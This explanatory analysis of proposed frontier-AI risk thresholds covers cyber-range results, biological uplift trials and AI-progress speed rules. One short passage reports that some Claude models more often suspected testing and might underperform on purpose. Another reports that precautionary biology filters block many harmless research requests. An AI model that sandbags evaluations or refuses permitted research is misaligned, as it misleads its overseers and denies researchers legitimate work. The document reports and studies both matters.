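| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

Each agent could use up to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), except GPT-4o, which was limited to 10 million. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 per cent, with no sign that the gains were levelling off, so a model that fails at one limit may succeed at a higher one.

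Models clearly improved a great deal between 2024 and April 2026, but the exact success rates are very uncertain because there were so few runs. In an earlier evaluation, Mythos Preview completed three runs in ten instead of six. Even a model that fails all ten runs might be able to finish, because a model that succeeds a quarter of the time would fail ten times in a row in about 6 per cent of tests.

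Anterola and colleagues propose several thresholds for stronger safeguards. A model crosses the lowest when it can complete the whole range with a fixed allowance of 100 million tokens. The higher ones apply to models that can find new software flaws by themselves, and to models that can break into well-defended targets from start to finish. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both crossed the lowest threshold in April 2026. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High and added safeguards, while Anthropic had no cyber threshold to apply to Mythos Preview.

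### Does the harm estimate support the threshold?

The harm estimate implies that a developer applying the limit would have had to act well before any model completed the range, so it gives no reason to put the threshold at the first complete run. In Anterola and colleagues' calculation, the range results affect only the two pathways against large enterprises, which together contribute 18 billion dollars. If a model never finishes the range, these pathways are set to zero, and the added harm is still 49.9 billion dollars. GPT-5.5's results would give 55.9 billion, and the earlier result for Mythos Preview about 58.9 billion. All of these are roughly fifty times the limit of one billion dollars or more.

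The 49.9 billion is doubtful because Anterola and colleagues assume that a model unable to finish the range would help with phishing and fraud as much as Mythos Preview. A weaker model would presumably help less, but they have no test results showing how much less. To set a threshold using expected harm, they would need an indicator for these common crimes, which make up 73 per cent of their total.

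They reply that they would keep the threshold even if the dollar estimate of harm changed, because no model had completed the range before 2026 and the first complete runs marked a real change in what AI could do. This is a reasonable argument for paying attention to the first complete run, but it makes the proposal an ordinary capability threshold, with the harm estimate used mainly to compare release conditions.

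#### Two estimates of the same success rate

Anterola and colleagues also calculate the chance of success against a large enterprise by multiplying the probabilities of each stage in an attack chain. They take these probabilities from a scenario in Murray and colleagues' cyber study in which a gang attacks a smaller business with ransomware. The result is 0.084, about a seventh of the 0.60 from the range.

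Part of the gap may arise because every run on the range enters the network the same way, which could make the first part of the attack easier than in reality. But even if entry always succeeded, the product would still be only 0.14. The two estimates also concern different attacks, since Murray and colleagues consider a gang that demands a ransom, while the agent on the range tries to take over the whole network. Anterola and colleagues varied the stages that are hardest on the range and got results between 0.05 and 0.12. They do not resolve the discrepancy and use 0.60 in the harm estimate. With 0.084 instead, the two pathways would contribute about $2.5 billion and the total would fall to about $52 billion. The choice therefore hardly affects the verdict on public access, but the discrepancy shows how little is known about the success rate of the attacks the threshold is meant to address.

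#### A safeguard against lucky runs that has no effect

To prevent a single lucky run from deciding the result, Anterola and colleagues also require the lower end of the confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero. They specify the Clopper–Pearson method, a standard way of finding which true rates are compatible with a given number of successes. With this method, the lower end is zero only when every run fails. One success in ten runs, for example, gives a lower end of about 0.25 per cent. The condition therefore has no effect, because any single success satisfies it.

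The chance of crossing the threshold then depends heavily on the number of runs. A model that can complete the range 2 per cent of the time has an 18 per cent chance of crossing it in ten runs and an 87 per cent chance in a hundred. Anterola and colleagues want testers to fix the number in advance, which would at least stop a company from choosing it after seeing the results. They could also require the lower end to exceed a higher value, such as 5 per cent. Two successes in ten runs would then fall short, with a lower end of 2.5 per cent, and three would be enough, with 6.7 per cent. But they would have to justify the 5 per cent, and they chose zero because a threshold between no success and some success is harder to dispute.

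### Gains for defenders

Anterola and colleagues set the benefits of AI for defenders to zero, although a model that finds flaws in software can also help its owners to fix them. They acknowledge that this matters most for phishing, email fraud and simple malware, where they believe defensive AI is most advanced. To see how much it could matter, they reduced the added harm from the four most common pathways:

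| Reduction in added harm from the common pathways | Total added harm |
|---|---|
| None | 67.9 billion dollars |
| 25% | 55.5 billion dollars |
| 50% | 43.1 billion dollars |
| 75% | 30.7 billion dollars |
| 100% | About 18 billion dollars |

The total stays far above one billion dollars even in the last row. But in this check, defenders stop only the extra attacks that AI brings. Better defences would also stop some of the attacks that would have happened anyway, and those attacks cost 500 billion dollars a year. If AI helped defenders cut that sum by 14 per cent, the saving would offset the whole 67.9 billion. Lukosiute and colleagues think it possible that AI will reduce cybercrime overall, though they say this needs more modelling and data.

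It is not known whether defenders could achieve 14 per cent, and attackers may benefit sooner than hospitals or small firms that are slow to install updates. The estimate of 67.9 billion therefore measures what attackers gain from AI. To know whether releasing a model makes the world worse off, a developer would have to estimate the defenders' gains in the same detail.

### Expert estimates and Bayesian networks

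Asking more people can improve the inputs. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The experts made their estimates alone, discussed them in an online workshop, and then revised them. For each quantity, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. Each scenario required about 50 such estimates from each expert, so the human panel covered only ransomware against smaller businesses. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues instructed an AI model to answer as five different experts.

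On the scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6 per cent of the humans' on average. Their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage were often lower, by up to 70 per cent. These differences multiplied, so the human panel's estimate of the increase in total harm could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. Murray and colleagues think the simulated experts may be too conservative. The humans may instead be too alarmed, and there is no record of past cases that could show which estimate is closer.

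The humans also disagreed most about quantities, especially for more capable models. This is a problem for Anterola and colleagues because their total is proportional to the number of extra attempts, which they estimate at 10 to 20 per cent for the common crimes without citing a source.

The results for individual scenarios also warrant caution. In seven of the nine, Murray and colleagues found that the best AI of late 2025 increased expected harm, most of all for phishing by amateurs. In the other two, ransomware against large enterprises and espionage by states, their model showed a decrease. The AI tools of the time may have hindered skilled attackers, or the decrease may have arisen because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than those in the baseline, which lowered the average. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

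Jackson and colleagues propose basing cyber thresholds on Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked quantities in which the probabilities for each quantity depend on the quantities that feed into it. For example, a model's score on a coding test might affect the chance that an attacker can write working malware, which in turn affects the chance that the attack succeeds. When an analyst enters a new test result, the program recalculates every probability that depends on it. Jackson and colleagues illustrate the idea with phishing but do not propose a specific threshold.

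Bayesian networks still depend on expert judgement, because someone has to supply the probabilities. Murray and colleagues' nine scenarios, for example, are Bayesian networks that use estimates from human or simulated experts as inputs. A network can represent connections that simple multiplication and addition leave out. A password stolen through phishing, for instance, may later give a ransomware gang access to a company. Anterola and colleagues treat phishing and ransomware as separate pathways and add them up, but they accept that a better model would link the two.

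### Many small crimes and a few disasters

The $1 billion limit comes from laws about single incidents, while the $67.9 billion is a yearly total of mostly small crimes. Anterola and colleagues reply that they use the limit only as a rough reference point and do not claim that any one attack would reach it.

In the model by Anterola and colleagues, such an attack would be extremely rare. Only two pathways, disruption of critical infrastructure and strategic attacks on a whole country, cause more than one billion dollars of damage per success on average. Together they account for less than 10 million dollars of the added harm. On these figures, AI would cause one additional success of this kind about every 380 years. This is reassuring only if one accepts the assumptions that Mythos Preview gives little help to the most capable attackers and that the newcomers it attracts nearly always fail.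 The model also counts only additional attempts, so it excludes any help to the state hackers who already carry out such attacks.

There is still a case for counting small crimes. Lukosiute and colleagues note that yearly cybercrime costs far exceed the damage from any single incident, including the 2017 WannaCry worm, for which high estimates are about $10 billion. They add that the European Union's code of practice may require developers to consider large numbers of small attacks as well as single disasters. One combined total does not show whether the harm comes from many small attacks or from one disaster. For a similar reason, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns against settling too early on simplified risk scores. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes an alternative, which is to estimate the probability that a system will exceed a given level of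 harm within a set period. A developer could estimate this separately for the yearly total and the worst single incident.

Researchers at GovAI have begun to model particular disasters separately. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, July 2026) considers worms that destroy data, and divides the risk into the attackers' capability, their willingness to attack and the resulting damage. It identifies one main bottleneck, the ability to develop exploits that spread through widely used software without any user action. A test for that ability would be a more natural trigger for safeguards than an estimate of total harm dominated by phishing. But past cases offer little help with the most extreme attacks. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page summarises a report by van der Merwe, who finds that to be catastrophic, an attack on the American power grid would have to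 leave around 100 million people without electricity for about a week. That is some ten thousand times more disruption than any cyberattack on a grid has caused.

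## Why does the same method not yet give a threshold for biological weapons?

The formula for expected harm can describe a biological attack, but analysts have almost no reliable numbers to put into it. When Anterola and colleagues applied the method to biology, they could describe what a threshold should look like but could not tell whether any model had crossed it. Instead, if companies cannot rule out that a model would help a novice make a biological weapon, they treat it as though it would. This caution is sensible given how little is known, but it blocks a lot of harmless research and does not show how large the danger is.

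### Biological thresholds at the three companies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have a threshold for helping attackers who have modest skills or resources. Anthropic and OpenAI add a higher threshold for helping more capable attackers, while Google DeepMind adds a lower one for less severe harm.

| Threshold | Who receives the help | What the model must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, tracked level | Attackers with low to medium resources | Help enough to create a material risk of attacks with significant but not severe harm |
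| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Attackers with low to medium resources | Help enough to cause additional expected harm at severe scale |
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds | Significantly help them make or obtain, and then use, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage |
| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Give meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, that enables them to create known threats |
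| Anthropic, novel weapons | Well-resourced teams | Take the place of the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons |
| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or nobody | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or make a regulated or new one without human help |

Google DeepMind's uplift level 1, Anthropic's threshold for non-novel weapons and OpenAI's High level describe roughly the same danger. Anterola and colleagues therefore think a common threshold at this level is feasible in principle, but they admit that the companies agree only on vague phrases. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, points out that OpenAI's High level could mean enabling 0.01 per cent of novices or all of them. If the same number of novices tried, the second reading would mean 10,000 times as many successful attacks as the first. Anthropic's phrase "significantly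 help" is similarly vague. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether a model passes the lower threshold.

Anthropic revised its upper threshold on 26 May 2026. The old wording covered models that could significantly help attackers, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledged in the same system card that, if this wording was read literally, Opus 4.7 and "many models already" gave significant help. Anthropic considered the literal reading a poor match for the danger it had in mind, and said the revision would "better track the threat model of concern" (Anthropic, 2026).

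Under the new wording, a model must be able to substitute for one of a small number of world-leading specialists, perhaps a few hundred people. A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes could then use the model to design and deploy a new weapon without having to recruit such a specialist. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that Anthropic calls the revision a clarification and not a change of substance. But the revision raised the ability a model needs, from giving significant help to replacing a leading specialist, and lowered the damage in question, from far beyond that of COVID-19 to comparable or worse. A model that met the old wording on a literal reading could therefore fall well short of the new one. Anterola and colleagues still quote the old wording in their July preprint.

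### Three quantities that nobody can check

Anterola and colleagues keep the cyber formula but would measure harm in casualties instead of dollars. Past events cannot confirm estimates of the number of attempts, the chance of success or the harm per success.

Sophisticated attempts are so rare that the historical record is weak evidence of how often to expect them. Suppose nobody had made such an attempt in 30 years. Even if the true rate were one every ten years, there would be a 5 per cent chance of seeing none in that time. The empty record would therefore be consistent with a rate of one attempt every ten years or one every thousand, and the expected harm is a hundred times greater at the first rate than at the second.

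Companies see some suspicious use of their models. In September 2026, CBS News reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development" (*Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*). A company can count such cases, but it may not know how many of the users planned an attack. If it stops them early, it also never learns whether they would have succeeded.

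Nobody has observed how often novices complete a whole biological attack, and the number of casualties is also hypothetical. Anterola and colleagues model only the chance of success. They give no values for the number of attempts or the harm per success, so even a perfect estimate of that chance would not give an expected number of casualties.

Although nobody can check an estimate for a whole attack, experiments can test parts of it. Researchers can give novices harmless laboratory tasks that need similar skills and see how many succeed.

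### Chained stages and substitutable routes

Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection. The main barrier to planning is information. Most later stages depend more on physical access or on tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by doing. As in a cyberattack, the chance of completing the whole attack is the product of the chances of completing each stage.

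Consider an invented attack with three stages. An attacker has a 0.5 chance of completing the planning stage and a 0.1 chance at each of two physical stages. The chance of completing all three is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1, which is 0.005 or 1 in 200. AI could change this in several ways:

| Change | Chance of success | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.005 | – |
| Planning always succeeds | 0.01 | 2 times |
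| One physical stage gains a second route with a 0.1 chance | 0.0095 | 1.9 times |
| One physical stage rises from 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.025 | 5 times |
| Every stage becomes 1.4 times as likely to succeed | 0.0137 | 2.7 times |

Even a model that answered every planning question perfectly could only double the chance of success, because half of the attackers could already complete that stage. In general, AI help at one stage can multiply the overall chance of success by at most 1 divided by the starting chance of completing that stage, which is 2 for planning and 10 for each physical stage. Help with information therefore matters little as long as the physical stages stay hard. But a doubling is still important if the danger is large enough, and easier planning might also persuade more people to try.

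If an attacker can complete a physical stage by either of two routes, each with a 0.1 chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.9 × 0.9), or 0.19. The attacker is almost twice as likely to succeed at that stage as with one route, although neither route has improved. Anterola and colleagues think that two of their six stages have such alternatives, and they warn that an analyst who considers only one route will underestimate the danger.

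The figure of 0.19 assumes that the two routes succeed or fail independently. But an attacker who fails at the first for lack of skill may well fail at the second for the same reason, and in the extreme case a second route does not raise the chance of success at all. Anterola and colleagues do not settle how far attackers can switch between routes, and they expect the answer to depend on the attacker.

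The physical barriers may also weaken. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes access to laboratories and sensitive materials as a barrier, though not an absolute one. Anterola and colleagues cite AI systems that draft laboratory protocols for non-specialists, and others that guide people through laboratory work with smart glasses and robots. They also cite a survey based on 130 expert interviews, in which about 76 per cent of experts were concerned about AI misuse in biology. None of this demonstrates a complete attack, and the survey doesn't measure how hard one would be, but it gives developers good reason to keep checking whether the physical stages are as hard as they assume.

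### What the uplift trials found

An uplift trial compares people who have a model's help with people who do not. In an early trial, Mouton and colleagues at RAND found no statistically significant difference in viability between attack plans from groups that could use a language model and plans from a group that had only the internet. Anterola and colleagues list this result beside GPT-4o, but RAND published the study in January 2024, before that model came out. The result is now mainly of historical interest.

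The best evidence on laboratory work comes from a randomised trial that Hong and co-authors reported in February 2026. The 153 participants, all novices, attempted a series of laboratory tasks, some with mid-2025 AI models and the rest with only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the whole series, compared with 6.6 per cent in the internet-only group. If the groups were about equal in size, about four people with AI and five without it finished, which is far too few to show whether AI helped or hindered.

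Hong and co-authors also combined the results of the separate tasks and estimated that people with AI were 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have somewhat reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but it does not rule out that the models helped. An uplift of 1.4 would matter if it applied at every stage of an attack, as the last row of the table above shows. Later models may help more, and no comparable trial of them seems to exist.

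Anthropic's own trials gave higher figures on a less direct measure. Anthropic compared the scores of laboratory protocols (written procedures) produced with and without Claude. According to Anterola and colleagues, scores were 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times as high with Claude Opus 4.5. The second figure was just below 2, the level Anthropic had set in advance as a warning sign. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5 and found that it made more critical errors.

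These figures come from small samples and have no confidence intervals, so both the rise and the later fall may be due to chance. They also measure the quality of a protocol, and a person whose protocol scores twice as high is not necessarily twice as likely to carry it out successfully. In Hong and co-authors' trial, hardly any novices completed the laboratory work, with or without AI.

A model might also recognise a trial and perform worse on purpose. Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which share an underlying model, suspected more often than other recent Claude models that they were being tested. Anthropic said this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

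The system cards from April 2026 give less precise results. Anthropic reported that no plan was both much improved by Mythos Preview and likely to succeed. OpenAI called the biological uplift from GPT-5.5 "modest". Both companies were assessing their own models, and neither gave a probability of success that an analyst could put into the formula.

### Which tests still measure progress

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so developers also give models written tests. A test is saturated when the best models score so highly that it can no longer distinguish between them. Anterola and colleagues assess these:

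| Test | What it mainly covers | Is it saturated? |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on biological threats | Information for planning | Yes |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended version | Finding faults in laboratory protocols | Nearly |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical laboratory knowledge | No, the best models score about 52% |
| TroubleshootingBench | Practical laboratory knowledge | No, but only OpenAI uses it |
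| Sequence-to-function modelling | Biological design | No, but only Anthropic uses it |

The saturated test covers planning, where further improvement matters least. Models have not yet reached the maximum score on the Virology Capabilities Test, so it can still measure their improvement. But human experts score only about 22 per cent on it, so the best models would have crossed a threshold set at expert level long ago.

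No test on the list specifically covers delivering a weapon, one of the physical stages. For cyber, the 32-step range lets testers watch an agent attempt an attack from start to finish. Biology has no equivalent that is unsaturated, accepted by several companies and complete. The uplift trials come closest, but only Anthropic runs them and outsiders cannot repeat them.

### A threshold that nobody can apply yet

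Anterola and colleagues nevertheless specify a threshold for the lower level of danger. Experts would estimate how much a model raises an attacker's chance of success at each stage, and would give a range for each estimate. As in the cyber method, a computer would combine these ranges. The result would be a spread of uplift ratios, each of which is the chance of completing the attack with AI divided by the chance without it. A model would cross the threshold if it met two conditions:

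1. The 90th percentile of the simulated ratios is above a figure fixed in advance, such as 2.
2. The uplift is concentrated at the stages with physical barriers or barriers of tacit knowledge.

As a precondition, the model must also perform at expert level on both the Virology Capabilities Test and ProtocolQA. The best models already do so on the Virology Capabilities Test.

The method still needs expert estimates for the hard stages. RAND's study had a clear baseline but judged whole plans instead of individual stages. Anthropic's trials cover much of the process but are limited to the laboratory. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett et al.) uses expert estimates for individual stages, but only for cyberattacks. A group led by the research organisation FAR.AI is now working on the problem for the European Union's AI Act.

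The threshold would have problems even with these estimates. Anterola and colleagues add the second condition because they think gains at the information stages leave the chance of success unchanged, but their own formula implies otherwise. In the invented example, perfect planning doubles the chance of success from 0.005 to 0.01, which also doubles expected harm. The condition makes sense if attackers already complete the planning stage nearly every time, or if high test scores do not lead to better planning in practice. Otherwise, it would miss a real increase in danger.

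The first condition depends heavily on how uncertain the experts are, because a 90th percentile above 2 means that at least a tenth of the simulated ratios exceed 2. Hong and co-authors' estimate illustrates this, although it concerns a typical task and not a whole attack. If one treats their interval as a 95 per cent interval that is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the 90th percentile is about 2.1, just over the limit. A trial four times as large with the same central estimate would give about 1.7, well under the limit, even though the model would be just as helpful. A cautious developer may want a threshold that works this way, since it rewards better evidence. But it also means that a model can cross the threshold simply because researchers are uncertain about its effect.

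The ratio also doesn't measure the absolute danger. A rise from 1 in 200 to 1 in 100 and a rise from 1 in 2 million to 1 in 1 million both give a ratio of 2. Using a ratio lets analysts avoid estimating the number of attempts and casualties, but the result is no longer a limit on expected harm. Anterola and colleagues also designed the threshold around mass-casualty attacks, so it could miss smaller attacks that exceed the 50 deaths in California's SB 53.

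### Treating a model as over the line

Anthropic describes its original policy as a set of if-then commitments, under which the company should introduce stricter safeguards if a model exceeded a certain level of ability. In biology, companies now introduce safeguards when they can no longer show that a model is below the threshold.

Anthropic did this for its lower threshold with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. OpenAI did the same when it launched ChatGPT agent, a system that can carry out tasks on a computer. It said it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but as a precaution it treated the launch as High. It later treated GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 as High too. Google DeepMind, by contrast, judged in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the company's threshold. It also sets earlier alert thresholds, meant to warn it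 before a model reaches that threshold.

The case for precaution is that unnecessary safeguards would cost far less than releasing a dangerous model without them. Suppose safeguards cost $10 million and would prevent an expected loss of $5 billion if the model were dangerous. They would be worth buying if the chance of danger were above 0.2 per cent. The company still needs rough estimates of these numbers, but it can be wrong by a factor of ten and often reach the same decision.

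But the rule does not specify how much doubt is enough. OpenAI bases its decisions on test results and "holistic judgment". Anthropic found it "less clear" whether it could rule out the upper threshold for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, but treated neither model as having crossed it. A company has more reason to resolve doubts in its own favour when the required safeguards are more expensive. Still, companies sometimes apply the rule at higher levels, as OpenAI did in August 2026 with Astra and the Critical cyber level.

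This caution hinders biologists in particular, because legitimate research can look like preparation for an attack. Suppose a model receives a million requests about biology, ten of them from would-be attackers. A filter that catches nine of the ten and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the rest would stop about 10,000 harmless requests. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic reduced biology blocks on that model by about 85 per cent in August 2026 because of false alarms, but continued to block areas such as virology and toxicology.

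Fable 5.2, from November, still blocks most biology research tasks, according to Help Net Security, although in early testing it blocked about 40 per cent fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1. When it blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 5, gives a weaker answer instead. Organisations can also apply for access to Mythos 5.2, which has looser safeguards. Anthropic says the safeguards on Fable 5.2 are as robust as before. If so, the extra blocks on Fable 5.1 inconvenienced researchers without improving safety.

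Precaution also makes the threshold less informative over time. Claude Opus 4 and Mythos Preview came out almost a year apart and have the same status under Anthropic's lower threshold, although models improved considerably in between. That status means Anthropic could not rule out that either model would seriously help novices, but it doesn't show how much more dangerous the later model is.

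## How does a threshold on the speed of AI progress work?

A company crosses a progress-rate threshold when its models' capability grows faster than a fixed past trend by a stated factor. To apply one, someone must choose a measure of capability, a past trend, a factor, and a period over which the faster growth must last. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind leave several of these choices open. Anterola and colleagues specify them, but they took their factor of five from OpenAI, the less strict of the two companies that give a number. A company could therefore progress at four times the past rate for years without crossing their threshold.

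### Speed thresholds at the three companies

| Threshold | How fast | Compared with | For how long | Must AI be the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (April 2026) | "double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities" | The rate expected without significant AI contributions to research | No fixed period, but explained as two years' progress in one | It must be plausible that automation is substantially responsible |
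| OpenAI, Critical | A new model generation "in 1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024" | 2024 | "several months" | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates" | Historical rates | Not stated | Yes |

Anthropic used this wording until July 2026, when version 3.4 of its policy replaced it. The Google DeepMind wording comes from version 3.0 of its framework, and version 3.1 still has a threshold of this kind.

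OpenAI gives the step from its model o1 to its model o3 as an example of a generation, and four weeks as an example of the faster pace. Four weeks is a fifth of 20 weeks, and at that pace about three steps would fit into three months. OpenAI does not explain how to tell whether two steps are the same size. It calls this speed test a lagging indicator, a sign that appears only after the feared change has begun. A model can also reach the Critical level through a leading indicator, a sign that appears beforehand. OpenAI's leading indicator is an AI agent that does research better than any human scientist.

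Anthropic's threshold covers a doubling that the company observes or expects, so Anthropic could act on a forecast. Google DeepMind gives no number, so a speed-up of 50 per cent might count as substantial, or the company might wait for a much larger one.

### Doubling progress and doubling productivity

In February 2026, Anthropic described its threshold as the ability to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the speed at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic clarified on 2 April that it meant the speed of capability improvement.

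In Anthropic's example, which Anterola and colleagues quote, a company in a normal year uses three times as much computing power and its algorithms become three times as efficient. Together, these gains equal a 9-fold increase in computing power. Doubling the rate of progress means making two normal years of progress in one, so the increase is 81-fold (9 × 9) rather than 18-fold.

The two readings differ greatly because researchers' productivity is only one driver of progress. Suppose that AI makes researchers twice as productive, that algorithms then improve twice as fast, and that computing power grows as before. Algorithms would become 9 times as efficient in a year instead of 3 times. Multiplied by the usual 3-fold growth in computing power, that gives a 27-fold increase. Normal progress is 9-fold a year, so a 27-fold increase equals 1.5 years of normal progress (9 to the power of 1.5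 is 27). The company would still be well short of Anthropic's threshold, even though it had doubled its researchers' productivity.

To reach 81 with the same computing power, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient in a year, which is three years of normal improvement. On the same assumptions, OpenAI's factor of five would require algorithms to improve nine times as fast as normal. A company might also buy more computing power, and AI might help it use its existing chips better. But if automation speeds up only the work on algorithms, research could change a great deal before a threshold for overall progress requires anyone to act.

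The clarification also changed the baseline that Anthropic compares progress with. The February wording used a fixed historical period, while the April wording uses the rate that Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions. The new baseline isolates the effect of AI better, since a company that doubles its budget would expect faster progress anyway. But nobody can observe how fast a company would have progressed without AI, so the new baseline is harder to check than the company's actual progress in 2024, which anyone can look up.

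### Is double speed for a year the same as five times for three months?

Anterola and colleagues argue that Anthropic's threshold and OpenAI's can be equivalent, because both add the same amount of progress to the normal trend. The extra progress, in years of normal progress, is:

extra progress = (speed ÷ normal speed − 1) × duration in years

Progressing at twice the normal speed for one year adds (2 − 1) × 1 = 1 year of progress. Progressing at five times the normal speed for three months also adds one year, since (5 − 1) × 0.25 = 1.

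The result is the same if capability grows exponentially. If r₀ is the normal annual growth rate and r the faster one, capability after t years is e^((r − r₀)t) times what it would have been at the normal rate. Doubling the rate for a year makes this factor e^(r₀). Growing at five times the normal rate for three months gives the same factor, because e^(4r₀ × 3/12) = e^(r₀).

OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds are equivalent only if "several months" means three. If OpenAI means six months, its threshold requires (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 2 extra years of progress, twice as much as Anthropic's. OpenAI does not specify the number, and six months is at least as natural a reading as three.

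Anterola and colleagues also assume that progress in 2024 was as fast as the average for 2018 to 2024. If it was 50% faster, OpenAI's threshold would require 1.5 times as much extra progress as Anthropic's, even over three months. Anthropic also used the longer period in February but had dropped it by April.

Even if both assumptions hold, different patterns of progress would trigger the two thresholds. The table treats Anthropic's threshold as a one-year average and doesn't account for whether AI caused the speed-up.

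| Speed during one year | Extra progress | Double for a year | Five times for three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times normal for three months, then normal | 1 year | Crossed | Crossed |
| 3 times normal for six months, then normal | 1 year | Crossed | Not crossed |
| 2 times normal all year | 1 year | Crossed | Not crossed |
| 4 times normal all year | 3 years | Crossed | Not crossed |

A company that moves at four times its normal speed for a year gains three extra years of progress without crossing the five-times threshold, while a company that moves at five times its normal speed for a single quarter crosses it after gaining only one extra year. If the two company thresholds are equivalent because each adds a year of progress, a more sensible common threshold would be one extra year of progress gained within any period of up to twelve months. All four companies in the table would cross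 that threshold.

### The five-times rule

Anterola and colleagues instead propose that a model crosses the threshold if it makes AI progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. They want a minimum that every company can accept, and they reason that a company willing to act when progress doubles in speed will also be willing to act when it is five times faster. Google DeepMind's threshold is compatible with a factor of either five or two, because the company doesn't define "substantially".

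A number would still be an improvement. Anthropic admitted in February 2026 that its pre-set capability levels had been far more ambiguous than it anticipated. The five-times rule replaces judgement with a calculation in three steps:

1. **Measure progress.** Anterola and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score per model that the research organisation Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks.
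2. **Fix a past trend.** They propose fitting a line to the scores of each company's models over a set period, either 2018 to 2024 or 2024 alone. The slope of the line is the company's normal speed in points a year.
3. **Compare the newest model with an earlier one.** The newest model must be the company's best so far. Its gain in points, divided by the time between the two releases, gives the current speed.

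The test is then:

(new score − earlier score) ÷ years between releases ≥ 5 × normal speed

The two releases must be at least three months apart. Some companies release models more often than that, so Anterola and colleagues let the analyst use an older model instead of the immediate predecessor.

The index suits this purpose because it combines easy benchmarks, which distinguish between weak models, with hard ones, which distinguish between strong models. A single scale can therefore cover several years, and Epoch can add harder benchmarks when models master the old ones. Anterola and colleagues considered METR's time horizon, which measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. They found it less suitable because, by May 2026, METR had only a few tasks left that the best models could not do.

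The trend has to come from a fixed period. Suppose progress became 1.5 times as fast every year, and analysts always compared it with the year before. They would measure a ratio of 1.5 each time and never see the threshold crossed, even though after five years progress would be 7.6 times as fast as at the start.

### The calculation for Claude Mythos Preview

Anterola and colleagues tested the rule on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, had come out only 61 days earlier, so they compared it with Claude Opus 4.5 instead. They took the gain from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the normal speed. The table also includes the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, calculated from the same scores.

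| Comparison | Scores | Days | Points a year | Multiple of trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 122 to 138 | 357 | 16.4 | 1 |
| Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | 145 to 152 | 73 | 35.0 | 2.1 |
| Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview | 152 to 161 | 61 | 53.9 | 3.3 |
| Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview | 145 to 161 | 134 | 43.6 | 2.66 |

Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold, because 2.66 is well below 5. It would have stayed below the threshold even with Opus 4.6 as the starting point.

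The threshold requires a gain of about 82 points a year, five times the normal rate of 16.4. That is about 20 points in a quarter, or 15 months of normal progress in three months. To meet the threshold over the 134 days between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, Anthropic would have had to gain 30 points, giving Mythos Preview a score of 175.

Anthropic was much closer to the thresholds when measured by extra progress, which is the basis for treating them as equivalent. Normal progress would have added about 6 points in those 134 days, but Anthropic gained 16, 10 more than the trend. On Anterola and colleagues' reading, both company thresholds require one extra year of progress, or about 16 extra points. If Anthropic had continued at the same speed, it would have gained those 16 extra points by about the beginning of July 2026. It would then have been on course to exceed double speed for the year,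 but would never have crossed the five-times threshold.

However, the measured speed depends heavily on the starting point. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in late February 2025, and Opus 4.5 scored only 7 points more nine months later, little more than half the normal speed. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Mythos Preview, Anthropic gained 23 points in a little over 13 months, only about 1.3 times the normal speed. The fast progress before Mythos Preview may have been a lasting acceleration or made up for a slow period. One pair of models isn't enough to tell which, and later models' scores are better evidence.

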